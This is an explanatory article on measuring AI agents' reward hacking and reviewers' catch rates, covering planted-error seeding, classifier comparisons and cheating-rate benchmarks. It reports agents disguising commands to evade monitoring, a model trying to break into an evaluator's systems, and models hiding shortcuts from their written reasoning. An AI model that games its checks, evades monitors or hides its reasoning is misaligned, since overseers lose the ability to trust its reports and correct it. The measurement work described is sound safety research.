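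The difficulty of a planted error depends on the agent's note as well as the faulty lines, since the note can anchor the reviewer's judgment, so the note is part of the seed too. To make the difficulty realistic, the developer can build real exploits into fresh changes, using some that reviewers caught at once and others that passed review and surfaced later. A few engineers who do not review for the team can then try to find the planted errors and sort them into easy, medium and hard.

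Somebody outside the review team keeps the list of seeds and inserts them. Each seed arrives from the same account as ordinary agent work, at an ordinary time of day, and goes to whichever reviewer would normally get it. Reviewers know that the programme exists, but not which items are seeds or how many there are. One or two seeds per hundred items is a sensible starting rate. A much higher rate would change how people review, as the evidence on rare targets below shows.

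A request for changes counts as a catch only if the reviewer identifies the planted fault. If they send the late-fee change back because a variable has a confusing name, they have missed the exploit. Seeds that nobody reviews count towards the coverage figure but not the catch rate. The record should also include the reviewer's depth, time and load, so that the developer can see how these relate to catches. It should count false alarms too, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

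The last step is to remove every seed before release. It is safest if the merge button on a seeded change only records the approval. The release process should also search for every seed on the list and stop if it finds one. Copies of seeds are easy to forget. Another agent may read a seeded branch as context for its own task, and a developer that trains models on approved work could reward an exploit that its own staff wrote. Whoever assembles the training data therefore also needs the list.

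### Two earlier uses

Programmers have discussed planting errors since the 1970s. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report that the Polytechnic Institute of New York prepared for the US Air Force, credits the idea to internal memoranda by H. D. Mills. The idea came from wildlife surveys, in which biologists release marked animals and see how many turn up in a later catch. In the software version, someone inserts known errors into a program and hands it to a debugger, who is not told how many there are or which they are. Mills wanted to use capture-recapture arithmetic to estimate how many errors remained in the program, but the share of seeded errors that the debugger finds is also a catch rate.

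The simplest model in the 1977 report assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, which, according to the report, "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland." If some real errors are hard to find and the seeds are all easy, the debugger will seem to catch a larger share of errors than they really do. The report's remedy is to sort errors by difficulty and plant seeds in the same proportions as the real ones. In one worked example, a debugger finds 24 of 60 easy seeds, 5 of 30 medium ones and none of 10 hard ones. The catch rate is 29% overall, but 40% for easy seeds and 17% for medium ones, so a developer who had planted only easy seeds would have reported 40%. The remedy requires knowing how difficult the real errors are to find, which is hard to judge before anyone has found them.

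Airports routinely use this method. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system reveals that the threat was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) lists three purposes: showing screeners threats more often, giving them feedback they would almost never get from real threats, and measuring their performance. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum. At the European airport in the study, screeners detected 88% of the projected threats.

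The airport system has a large advantage over code review because the gun exists only in the image. Screeners have nothing to remove from the bag, whereas a planted exploit is working code that could run.

### Why rare faults are easy to miss

The 88% comes from a task in which planted threats vastly outnumber real ones, and that affects how people search. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) varied how often a target appeared in a simulated screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in professionals who had just completed their training.

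One plausible explanation is that people stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing. Another is that they want more evidence before they raise an alarm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second. When targets were rare, people were no worse at telling a target from its surroundings, but they became much more reluctant to report one. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, which is probably somewhat too high because the smaller studies tended to report the largest shifts.

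This is why heavy seeding inflates the catch rate. Suppose that 1% of the changes in a queue contain a real exploit, and that reviewers behave like the people Wolfe and colleagues tested, catching about 70% of the exploits. If the developer adds seeds until 10% of the changes contain a fault, reviewers catch about 84% of the faults. That rate is accurate while the seeding lasts, and it may hold for the real exploits too if they resemble the seeds. But it is too high for the months before the seeding began and for every team whose queue has no seeds. Nobody has shown that code reviewers respond to rarity as strongly as people searching pictures do, so the size of the error is a guess, though its direction is less doubtful.

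The effect can also persist after heavy seeding ends. In the study of new airport screeners described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the agents checked five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many banned objects. They did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again. A developer who seeds heavily in one month could therefore raise the catch rate in the next. For tracking a trend, keeping the seeding rate constant across periods matters more than whether it is one seed per hundred items or two.

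Some developers might want the inflation because it means reviewers catch more, but the benefit appears to be narrow. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, people searched for two letters, but for some of them every planted target was the same letter. Those people got better at finding that letter but not the other one. Wolfe and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in a task that mixed common and rare targets, where people missed 11% of the most common type and 52% of the rarest. Reviewers who often see planted hard-coded answers may therefore get better at spotting hard-coded answers but still miss changes to the test scripts. Planting cases is also not always the best way to improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

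A developer should tell reviewers which planted errors they missed, but confirming each correct approval could make them less likely to flag the next problem. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because nearly every message confirmed that there had been nothing to find.

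If models improve and real exploits become rarer, reviewers may well miss a larger share of those that remain, whether or not errors are planted. The catch rate could then fall even though reviewers are trying as hard as before.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic published the most informative test on a coding agent in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment and approved or refused its requests to run commands. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command was harmless.

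The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Swapping only one prompt per session keeps danger rare, so the test itself does not inflate the catch rate, and with 1,053 people the overall figure is precise to about two percentage points either way. The decline over a session is harder to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, not one person's early and late decisions. Unless the timing of the swap was random, those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. If the decline is real, the low-prevalence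 effect would help explain it, since someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts in a row has good reason to expect another. Tiredness or a wish to finish would produce the same pattern.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, which probably made them less careful than an engineer with access to a live database. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have made catches more likely. The announcement does not list the commands, so readers cannot judge how obvious the danger was.

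Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it used the same announcement to promote auto mode, claiming that teams and businesses using it ship about 25% more pull requests. Having an outside vendor record the answers limits one kind of bias, but Anthropic still chose which commands to test and which people to compare with its product. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for modest flaws to explain. But the numbers apply to paid testers approving single commands, so 13.6% can't be used as the catch rate of people who review finished code.

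### Comparing people with classifiers

Catch rates alone make an incomplete comparison, because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also reports false alarms for an earlier version of the classifier, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' everyday use of the tool. That rate is the result of two stages. A fast first stage, instructed to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of the actions, and a slower second stage re-examined those. The second stage removed most of the false alarms but also let more dangerous actions through.

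Anthropic tested that version on two sets of dangerous actions. The first contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company, and the classifier missed 5.7% of them. The second contained 52 actions that Claude had taken or tried to take in real sessions, going beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17%. The gap is consistent with artificial cases being easier to catch, but that would not be the only cause, because the two sets also contain different kinds of action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" a pull request had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Clearly dangerous commands without that ambiguity would seldom expose this weakness, so the 89% may make the classifier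 look better than it is.

Even the 52 real cases are a selected group, because they come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to catch.

Evidence from ordinary use also favours the classifier. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, this comparison uses real work, but users chose their own mode and may also give the agent different tasks depending on the mode they choose. Neither figure includes sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

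Classifiers, like human reviewers, should be tested on new planted errors. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted attacks in real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that had succeeded, so that Anthropic could strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If Apollo had reused the first set, the result could have reflected fixes for those particular attacks. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

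Anthropic writes that someone who checks every action attentively might be worse off switching to its classifier, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment measured what typical users do, and careful reviewers might do much better. A developer can find out how well its own reviewers do by planting errors in their queue.

### Whether people catch what the classifier misses

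Many developers will use both a classifier and human reviewers, and they mainly need to know whether the reviewers catch what the classifier lets through. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. With these figures and the two totals, readers can calculate all four outcomes by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
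|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed (6 out of 116). If the two checks failed independently, testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. With so few catches, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, but chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. The most likely reason for the gap is that some commands look harmless to both people and classifiers.

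A developer who assumed that the testers and the classifier miss commands independently would multiply the testers' 86.4% miss rate by the classifier's 11.0% and expect 9.5% of dangerous commands to get past both. In fact 10.4% did. The error is small here only because the testers caught so few. Better reviewers might catch 60% of all dangerous commands, but with a catch rate that fell by the same proportion as the testers' on commands the classifier missed. Multiplying would then give a combined miss rate of 4.4%, while the real one would be about 8.5%.

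Adding people to the classifier raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The experiment did not test a person working behind a classifier, so it does not settle how much people can add. Such a person would answer far fewer prompts and might read each one properly. But a smaller share of those prompts would be dangerous, since the classifier would already have stopped most of the dangerous ones. Research on rare targets suggests that the person would then miss more of those that remained.

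A seeding programme should send the same planted errors past every layer of checking and record which layers catch each one, because you can't tell from separate catch rates for the AI and human reviewers how many exploits get past both.

### How many seeds a developer needs

Catch rates from a handful of seeds jump about by chance. If reviewers catch 60% of faults, ten seeds will quite often produce four catches one month and eight the next with no change in the reviewers. The number needed depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (its statistical power), the number of seeds in each of the two periods is approximately

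n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the catch rates before and after. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a fall from 60% to 45%, this gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0225, or about 170 seeds per period.

| Fall in catch rate | Seeds needed per period |
|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | about 40 |
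| 60% to 45% | about 170 |
| 60% to 50% | about 385 |
| 60% to 55% | about 1,530 |

These figures count only the planted errors that somebody reviews, so a team with 68% review coverage has to plant about half as many again. Detecting a collapse in the catch rate from 60% to 30% would take fairly few planted errors. Detecting a decline of a few points a quarter would take many more, and Rasmussen's account of drifting safeguards gives reason to expect that kind of slow decline.

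The need for many seeds conflicts with the need to keep them rare. If a team reviews 800 changes a month and makes 2% of them seeds, it collects 16 results a month and needs more than ten months to reach 170. To get an answer every month, it would have to plant about one seed for every five ordinary changes, and its reviewers would soon be working in conditions unlike the ones it wants to measure. Teams that review more changes can reach 170 sooner. The software firm that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, with people reviewing 68% of them by the end. At the same 2%, it would collect 170 results in a little under two months.

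Smaller teams can pool results with other teams that review similar work. They can also compare each new period with a long earlier record instead of a single earlier period, which roughly halves the number of new seeds needed once that record is long enough. A third option is to measure only the highest risk tier, where a missed exploit matters most.

The formula assumes that each seed is a separate trial, which is only partly true. Some reviewers are much stricter than others, and if the strict ones receive most of the seeds in spring and few in autumn, the catch rate will fall even if no reviewer has changed. Giving each reviewer about the same share of seeds in both periods removes most of this problem. Splitting the results by type of exploit also makes them less precise. With 170 seeds, an overall rate of 60% is accurate to within about seven points. If those seeds are divided evenly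 among five types, each type's rate is accurate only to within about 16 points, so a developer can use the breakdown to find blind spots but not to track small changes in them.

### Seeds that look planted

A planted error tests attention only if reviewers can't tell it was planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 images from their own airport with fake threats projected into them. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. Sometimes the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or floated at an odd angle in a neatly packed tray. Other images were technically sound but implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. The screeners found flaws in 65% of the images of trays of loose items, compared with 8% of those of bags and suitcases.

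Screeners who learn to spot such flaws can score well without looking for weapons. Code reviewers may likewise recognize a seeded change because it touches a file that agents never edit or lacks the usual trail of failed attempts. Seeds by the same engineer may also share phrasing in their notes. Reviewers talk to each other, so a seed that one has caught may be useless with the rest of the team a day later. The developer should retire each seed after a few uses and ask reviewers, after they give their verdict, whether they had suspected a test.

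As a further check, the coordinator inserts dummy seeds, which are sound changes that arrive by the same route as the planted errors. If reviewers query the dummies more often than other sound changes, they have learned to recognise the route, and the catch rate overstates how often they catch real errors.

A seed can be easier to catch than a real exploit even if reviewers can't tell it was planted. Undercover tests at airports suggest how large the difference might be. Police Magazine (2007) reported that screeners at Los Angeles International missed 75% of 70 attempts by undercover agents to carry bomb parts through, and that those at Chicago O'Hare missed 60% of 75. These results are much worse than the 88% hit rate on projected images, but the comparison is inexact because the undercover agents tested whole checkpoints, in another country and many years earlier. The agents may also have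 hidden the parts better than stored images can show.

A software developer can run a similar check by having an expert use everything they know about the team's habits to try to get exploits past it. If reviewers catch most of the ordinary planted errors but hardly any of the expert's, the ordinary ones are probably too easy. If training favours exploits that reviewers miss, the ones they see in future could resemble the expert's more than today's do.

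### Consent

Planting faults deceives the people who review them. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately faulty patches to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, without asking them first. The researchers were studying "hypocrite commits", patches that look helpful but introduce a flaw. According to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*, they used false identities. In April 2021, after more questionable patches arrived from the university, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned its submissions.

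None of the faulty code reached the main version of the kernel, as TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reported. The harm came from the loss of trust, which left kernel developers feeling obliged to recheck the nearly 400 patches the university had submitted since 2018. The discussion under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) mentions that the Linux Foundation's advisory board thanked 85 developers for helping with this, and that one reviewer had earlier spent time trying to mentor the supposed newcomer. The university apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

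Readers of LWN disagreed about how serious the offence was. One pointed out that companies send their staff fake phishing emails without asking each employee, and thought it absurd to compare a bad patch with a medical experiment. Another replied that someone senior approves a phishing test and that employees accept this monitoring as a condition of employment. The kernel developers had not agreed to be tested, and no one with authority over their project knew about the test.

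A company that seeds its own review queue can meet those conditions fairly easily. It can tell reviewers in advance that some items will be tests, without saying which, and name a person outside the team who approves each seed and can call it off. Anthropic's testers similarly knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Advance notice probably makes reviewers a little more alert, but the effect on the catch rate should be tolerable as long as the notice stays in force in every period. The company should never send seeds to outside projects whose maintainers have not agreed to take part, even if its product depends on their code.

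Consent also depends on how the results are used. The EU rules tie retraining to each screener's own hit rate, which may be right for a job in which one miss can kill. A software team that did the same would give its reviewers a reason to hunt for seeds and warn each other about them. With only a few seeds per person per quarter, it would also punish people largely for bad luck. The team can instead report a single catch rate for the whole group and show each reviewer privately which seeds they missed.

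## Measuring how often models exploit their checks

The catch rate measures how well reviewers find exploits. Developers also need to know how many exploits occur and whether that number is changing. The rate they measure depends on what they count, what they divide by and where they look, so changing any of these can change the rate even if the models stay the same.

### What counts as an exploit

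Organisations that publish cheating rates don't all count the same thing. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, described systems that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a broader definition in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It counts any action outside the task's scope or against its rules that the model takes to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. An agent that looks up a published solution against the rules has cheated by AISI's definition, even if the scoring code worked perfectly.

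AISI also counts attempts. A failed attempt isn't an exploit in the sense used so far, because it doesn't satisfy the check. But a developer should count attempts separately, because the number of successes depends partly on how many loopholes engineers have closed. In the late-fee example, if engineers hide the test file, the agent can no longer copy the five fees, and the number of exploits falls even if the agent still looks for the file.

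A written rule can settle most of the disputes in advance. Each work item counts once, however many exploits it contains, because AISI found that models sometimes try several methods in one run. It is not an exploit for an agent to read the test file and then write a working function. Returning memorised fees counts as an exploit even if the agent admits it in its note, because the tests still pass without a working function, but the record should show that the agent told the reviewer. The record should also show when several exploits have one origin. In an experiment that Constantin (2026) describes in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, one agent's trick for fooling a grader spread through a group of 100 in 27 minutes.

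Two people should judge each suspected exploit separately, without knowing which model version produced it, and a third should decide if they disagree. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) used a similar method on 1,200 pairs of model responses, accepting a label when at least two of three people agreed. A language model can probably judge the clear cases. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems that were easy to cheat on and checked three automated detection methods against human review. A language model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

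The judges' standards can drift too. Mixing some already decided cases into each new batch can reveal this. If the judges confirmed 24 of 40 such cases as exploits the first time and now confirm 30, part of any recent rise in confirmed exploits comes from the change in their standards.

Severity should depend on what would have happened if nobody had noticed the exploit, because the actual harm depends partly on whether someone caught it. A shortcut in a throwaway script might get the lowest grade. The late-fee function would get a higher one, because customers would pay the wrong amount. The highest grade would cover exploits that weaken tests, monitors or permissions protecting other work, or that reach outside the agent's environment. The developer should publish the number of exploits at each grade instead of a weighted average, in which a drop in trivial shortcuts could hide a single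 very serious case.

AISI describes one attempt that would belong in the highest grade. AISI had accidentally misconfigured a cybersecurity test, which made it impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and this set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and would not have been included in a count of successful exploits.

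### Exploits per task and per opportunity

Suppose agents complete 10,000 tasks in a quarter and auditors, who for simplicity miss nothing, confirm 40 exploits. That is 0.4% of tasks. But most tasks may offer no shortcut worth taking. If only 500 of them did, the agents exploited 8% of their opportunities. The two rates are linked:

exploits per task = share of tasks with an opportunity × exploits per opportunity

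Here that is 5% × 8% = 0.4%. Suppose that in the next quarter the company gives its agents more work with weak tests, so that 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks offer an opportunity. If the agents behave as before, they produce 80 exploits and the rate per task doubles to 0.8%. If a better model halves the rate per opportunity to 4%, the company again counts 40 exploits, and the rate per task stays at 0.4% even though the model has improved and the tests have become worse.

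The rate per task shows how many exploits reach the reviewers, and the rate per opportunity comes closer to measuring the model's behaviour. A developer needs both, but opportunities are hard to count in real work. Auditors must look for shortcuts in a random sample of all tasks, including those where the agent behaved well, and they will miss some of the shortcuts. A more capable model may also find shortcuts that no auditor thought of, so an opportunity for one model isn't necessarily an opportunity for another.

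Planting the opportunities makes them easier to count, but some of them don't work. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* introduces 8,993 model-written tasks for training and measuring reward hacking. When people checked a sample, 88% of the scenarios meant to be exploitable worked reliably as intended. If the same were true of 500 planted opportunities, only 440 would work reliably, and 40 exploits would be a rate of 9.1% instead of 8%. This error has little effect on a trend if it stays constant, but it matters more if someone repairs the faulty scenarios halfway through the series.

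### Rerunning a fixed test set

The cleanest way to compare model versions is to give each one the same tasks with the same planted opportunities to exploit the checks. The tasks should resemble ordinary work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents tasks that require several steps of tool use. The agents can skip a verification step, infer the answer from data near the task, or tamper with functions used in the evaluation. Some tasks are chained together, and the length of the chain serves as a proxy for the length of an assignment.

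Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a public tracker in early December 2026 that includes a reward-hacking test with 25 scenarios. Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, but Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

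The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be a quirk of the scoring, but smaller differences should be interpreted cautiously because there are only 25 scenarios. A model would score 4% if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it had a 4% chance of cheating in every scenario. Training might remove the first problem quickly, while the second is a general tendency that is likely to appear in other work. Publishing the rate for each scenario would show which problem a model has.

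Even the lowest score isn't negligible in daily use. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a rate "very close to 0%", because agents meet opportunities to exploit their checks many times a day. At 0.8%, agents that met 1,000 comparable opportunities a day would produce about eight exploits.

These percentages are specific to the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That is almost three times its rate on Gray Swan's test, though it was still the most honest model in the CheatBench comparison, ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Rankings can also change between tests. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that METR detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol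 than in any public model it had evaluated before, while AISI's tests put the same model slightly below the older GPT-5.4. A developer therefore can't switch tests partway through a series of measurements.

Small changes within a test can also make its results hard to compare over time. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found that results across its four scenarios were highly sensitive to variations in the prompt. One of the researchers behind CheatBench told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control, so adding that line to the test could lower the rate without any change to the model. The developer should keep the prompts, tools and time limits the same, along with the tasks.

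Rerunning an old model alongside each new one is a useful control. The old model hasn't changed, so if its exploit rate moves by more than chance would explain, something in the test or the scoring has changed. This control doesn't protect against leaks. If the scenarios end up in training data, a new model may learn to behave well in those 25 situations alone. The control also won't reveal kinds of exploit that the test doesn't allow. To address both problems, the developer can add new scenarios every quarter and report their results separately until there are enough earlier results for comparison.

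### Why upgrades cause jumps

People's habits usually change gradually, which is how Rasmussen pictured the drift towards accidents. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, normally stay fixed between updates. If its exploit rate on live work changes between updates, the cause is usually a change in the tasks, the instructions or the surrounding software. An upgrade replaces all of the model's learned behaviour in a day.

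Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) lists exploit rates of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. The models belong to different product lines, so the gap doesn't measure Google's progress. But a company that moved its agents from Flash to Neon would go from 628 exploits per 1,000 comparable opportunities to 80. A drop that large would make it hard to see the effects of slow changes in the company's tasks or prompts.

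AISI ran each model 475 times on its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the differences between versions could easily be due to chance. AISI saw no clear tendency for cheating to rise or fall with capability. It thinks the details of training matter a great deal, which would explain why similarly capable models can cheat at very different rates and why the next model's rate can't be predicted from a trend line.

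Because upgrades can cause abrupt changes in the exploit rate, an average across all of a developer's models can mislead. Suppose one model exploits its checks on 1% of its tasks and another on 8%. If the second model handles a tenth of the work, the overall rate is 1.7%. If staff come to prefer it and give it half the work, the overall rate rises to 4.5%, although neither model has changed. The developer should track each version's rate separately and, at every changeover, run the old and new versions on the same kinds of work for a few weeks.

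### Random audits of live work

To measure how often exploits occur in a developer's real work, auditors have to pick finished items at random and examine each one at full audit depth. A test set can't measure this rate. Random selection matters because the items that reviewers find suspicious, or that users complain about, are a poor guide to the rest.

The main weakness of random audits is that they find few exploits when exploits are rare, as they may be. If 1% of items contain an exploit and auditors examine 300 items a month, they should find three on average, assuming they miss none. They will find none in about one month in twenty, and six or more in about one in twelve. Detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 audits in each period, by the formula used earlier for seeded errors. Few teams can do that many every month, so audits are better for estimating the overall exploit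 rate over a quarter or two than for warning quickly of a rise.

A developer can learn more from the same auditing effort by auditing high-risk work more heavily, as long as it corrects the overall exploit rate for the uneven sampling. Suppose a tenth of all items are high-risk and 5% of those contain an exploit, compared with 0.5% of the rest. The true overall rate is 0.95%. If half the audits go to high-risk items, 2.75% of the audited items will contain an exploit, so the developer has to weight each tier's rate by that tier's share of the work before reporting an overall figure. Without this weighting, a team that shifted more of its audits to high-risk items would report a rising exploit rate even if the true rate hadn't changed.

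Exploit rates from different periods are also hard to compare when the agents' work changes, because agents that move from writing documentation to writing payment code have different opportunities to exploit their checks. A change of auditors causes a similar problem, since a new team with better tools will find exploits that the old one missed. Adjusting the count for missed exploits requires knowing what share of exploits each team catches.

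### Flags from monitors and staff

An automated monitor can read far more work than any auditor and react within minutes. But its flags are unconfirmed, and most may be wrong when exploits are rare. Akter and colleagues' detector caught 78.6% of the gaming cases that people had identified and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound responses. About 17% of the responses in their data involved gaming, so roughly three quarters of the flags were right.

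With the same error rates and 10,000 work items, of which 1% contain an exploit, a monitor would raise about 693 flags, and only 79 of them would point to real exploits. If a better model produced 50 exploits instead of 100, the number of flags would fall by about 5%, to 656. A count of unchecked flags can therefore stay almost flat while the exploit rate halves or doubles. People need to check the flags, or at least a random sample of them, before plotting a trend.

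Some evidence suggests that such signals come early. Akter and colleagues trained language models against an automated judge and tested them at ten checkpoints during training. The models learned to raise their scores by adding bullet points and headings, and the correlation between one judge's scores and human preferences fell from 0.84 to 0.61. The detector flagged the problem a median of three checkpoints before human raters noticed a drop in quality. But these were mostly formatting tricks in tasks such as summarisation, and the warning came within a single training run, so the lead time for exploits in a company's software work is unknown.

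OpenAI's monitoring shows why a monitor's count has to be reported with its scope. The company's monitor covers 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and the uncovered traffic came mainly from unusual or local setups. When OpenAI announced the monitor in March 2026, it was based on GPT-5.4 Thinking and could read everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning. It found agents that had disguised commands to get past monitoring or called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions.

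The monitor also flagged everything that employees had reported on their own. This is reassuring, but it is a weak test because employees report only what they happen to notice. Staff reports help find new kinds of exploit that no monitor is looking for, but they are a poor way to measure trends. People report more after a widely discussed incident and less when they are busy or when earlier reports led to no action.

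OpenAI's monitoring covered nearly all coding traffic but left out a large part of what its models were doing. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR described a three-week test in which one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI says it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

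That extension could greatly raise the count even if no model became worse, because models try many shortcuts during training, some of which later training removes. Suppose a company monitors a million coding sessions a month and confirms 200 exploits, a rate of 0.02%. It then adds 500,000 training attempts containing 5,000 exploits. The total rises to 5,200 and the rate to about 0.35%, seventeen times as high, because the company now monitors training too. A manager who judged the safety team by this increase would be penalizing it for better monitoring.

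The developer can fix this by continuing the old series for the old traffic and starting a new one for training runs. Before replacing the monitor's own model, the developer can also run the old and new monitors on the same stored sessions and compare how many confirmed exploits each finds.

### When exploits disappear from the written reasoning

Many monitors rely on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. In October 2026, Google described a case in which a model's chain of thought became less reliable while appearing to improve. Dragan and Popa (2026) explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning during a training run. Training could therefore reward the model for not mentioning a shortcut as well as for not taking it.

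Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

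These percentages have different denominators. The 61% describes how often certain terms appear, not a fall in openly discussed exploits. The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of all the exploits, so they don't measure how many exploits there were. To see how the numbers fit together, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the total rose in line with the suspicious solution features.

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
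|---|---|---|---|
| All exploits | 100 | 126 | up 26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 | down 10% |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 | about four times as many |

On this assumption, a perfect reader of the model's reasoning would have reported 10% fewer exploits, even though exploits had increased by a quarter. A cruder monitor that searched for particular words would have reported 61% fewer. If the number of openly discussed exploits had fallen by 61%, the final share of 36.4% would imply that total exploits had fallen by about 45%, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in suspicious solutions. The true total is uncertain because the solution features are only an indirect sign of exploits. Whatever the total, the share that a reader of the reasoning could have caught fell from at most 88.8% to at most 63.6%.

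In a similar run that Google used for comparison, after it hid the model's thoughts, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the effect, although the comparison covers only two small runs, neither of them part of a production model. The size of the effect could be quite different in a large run.

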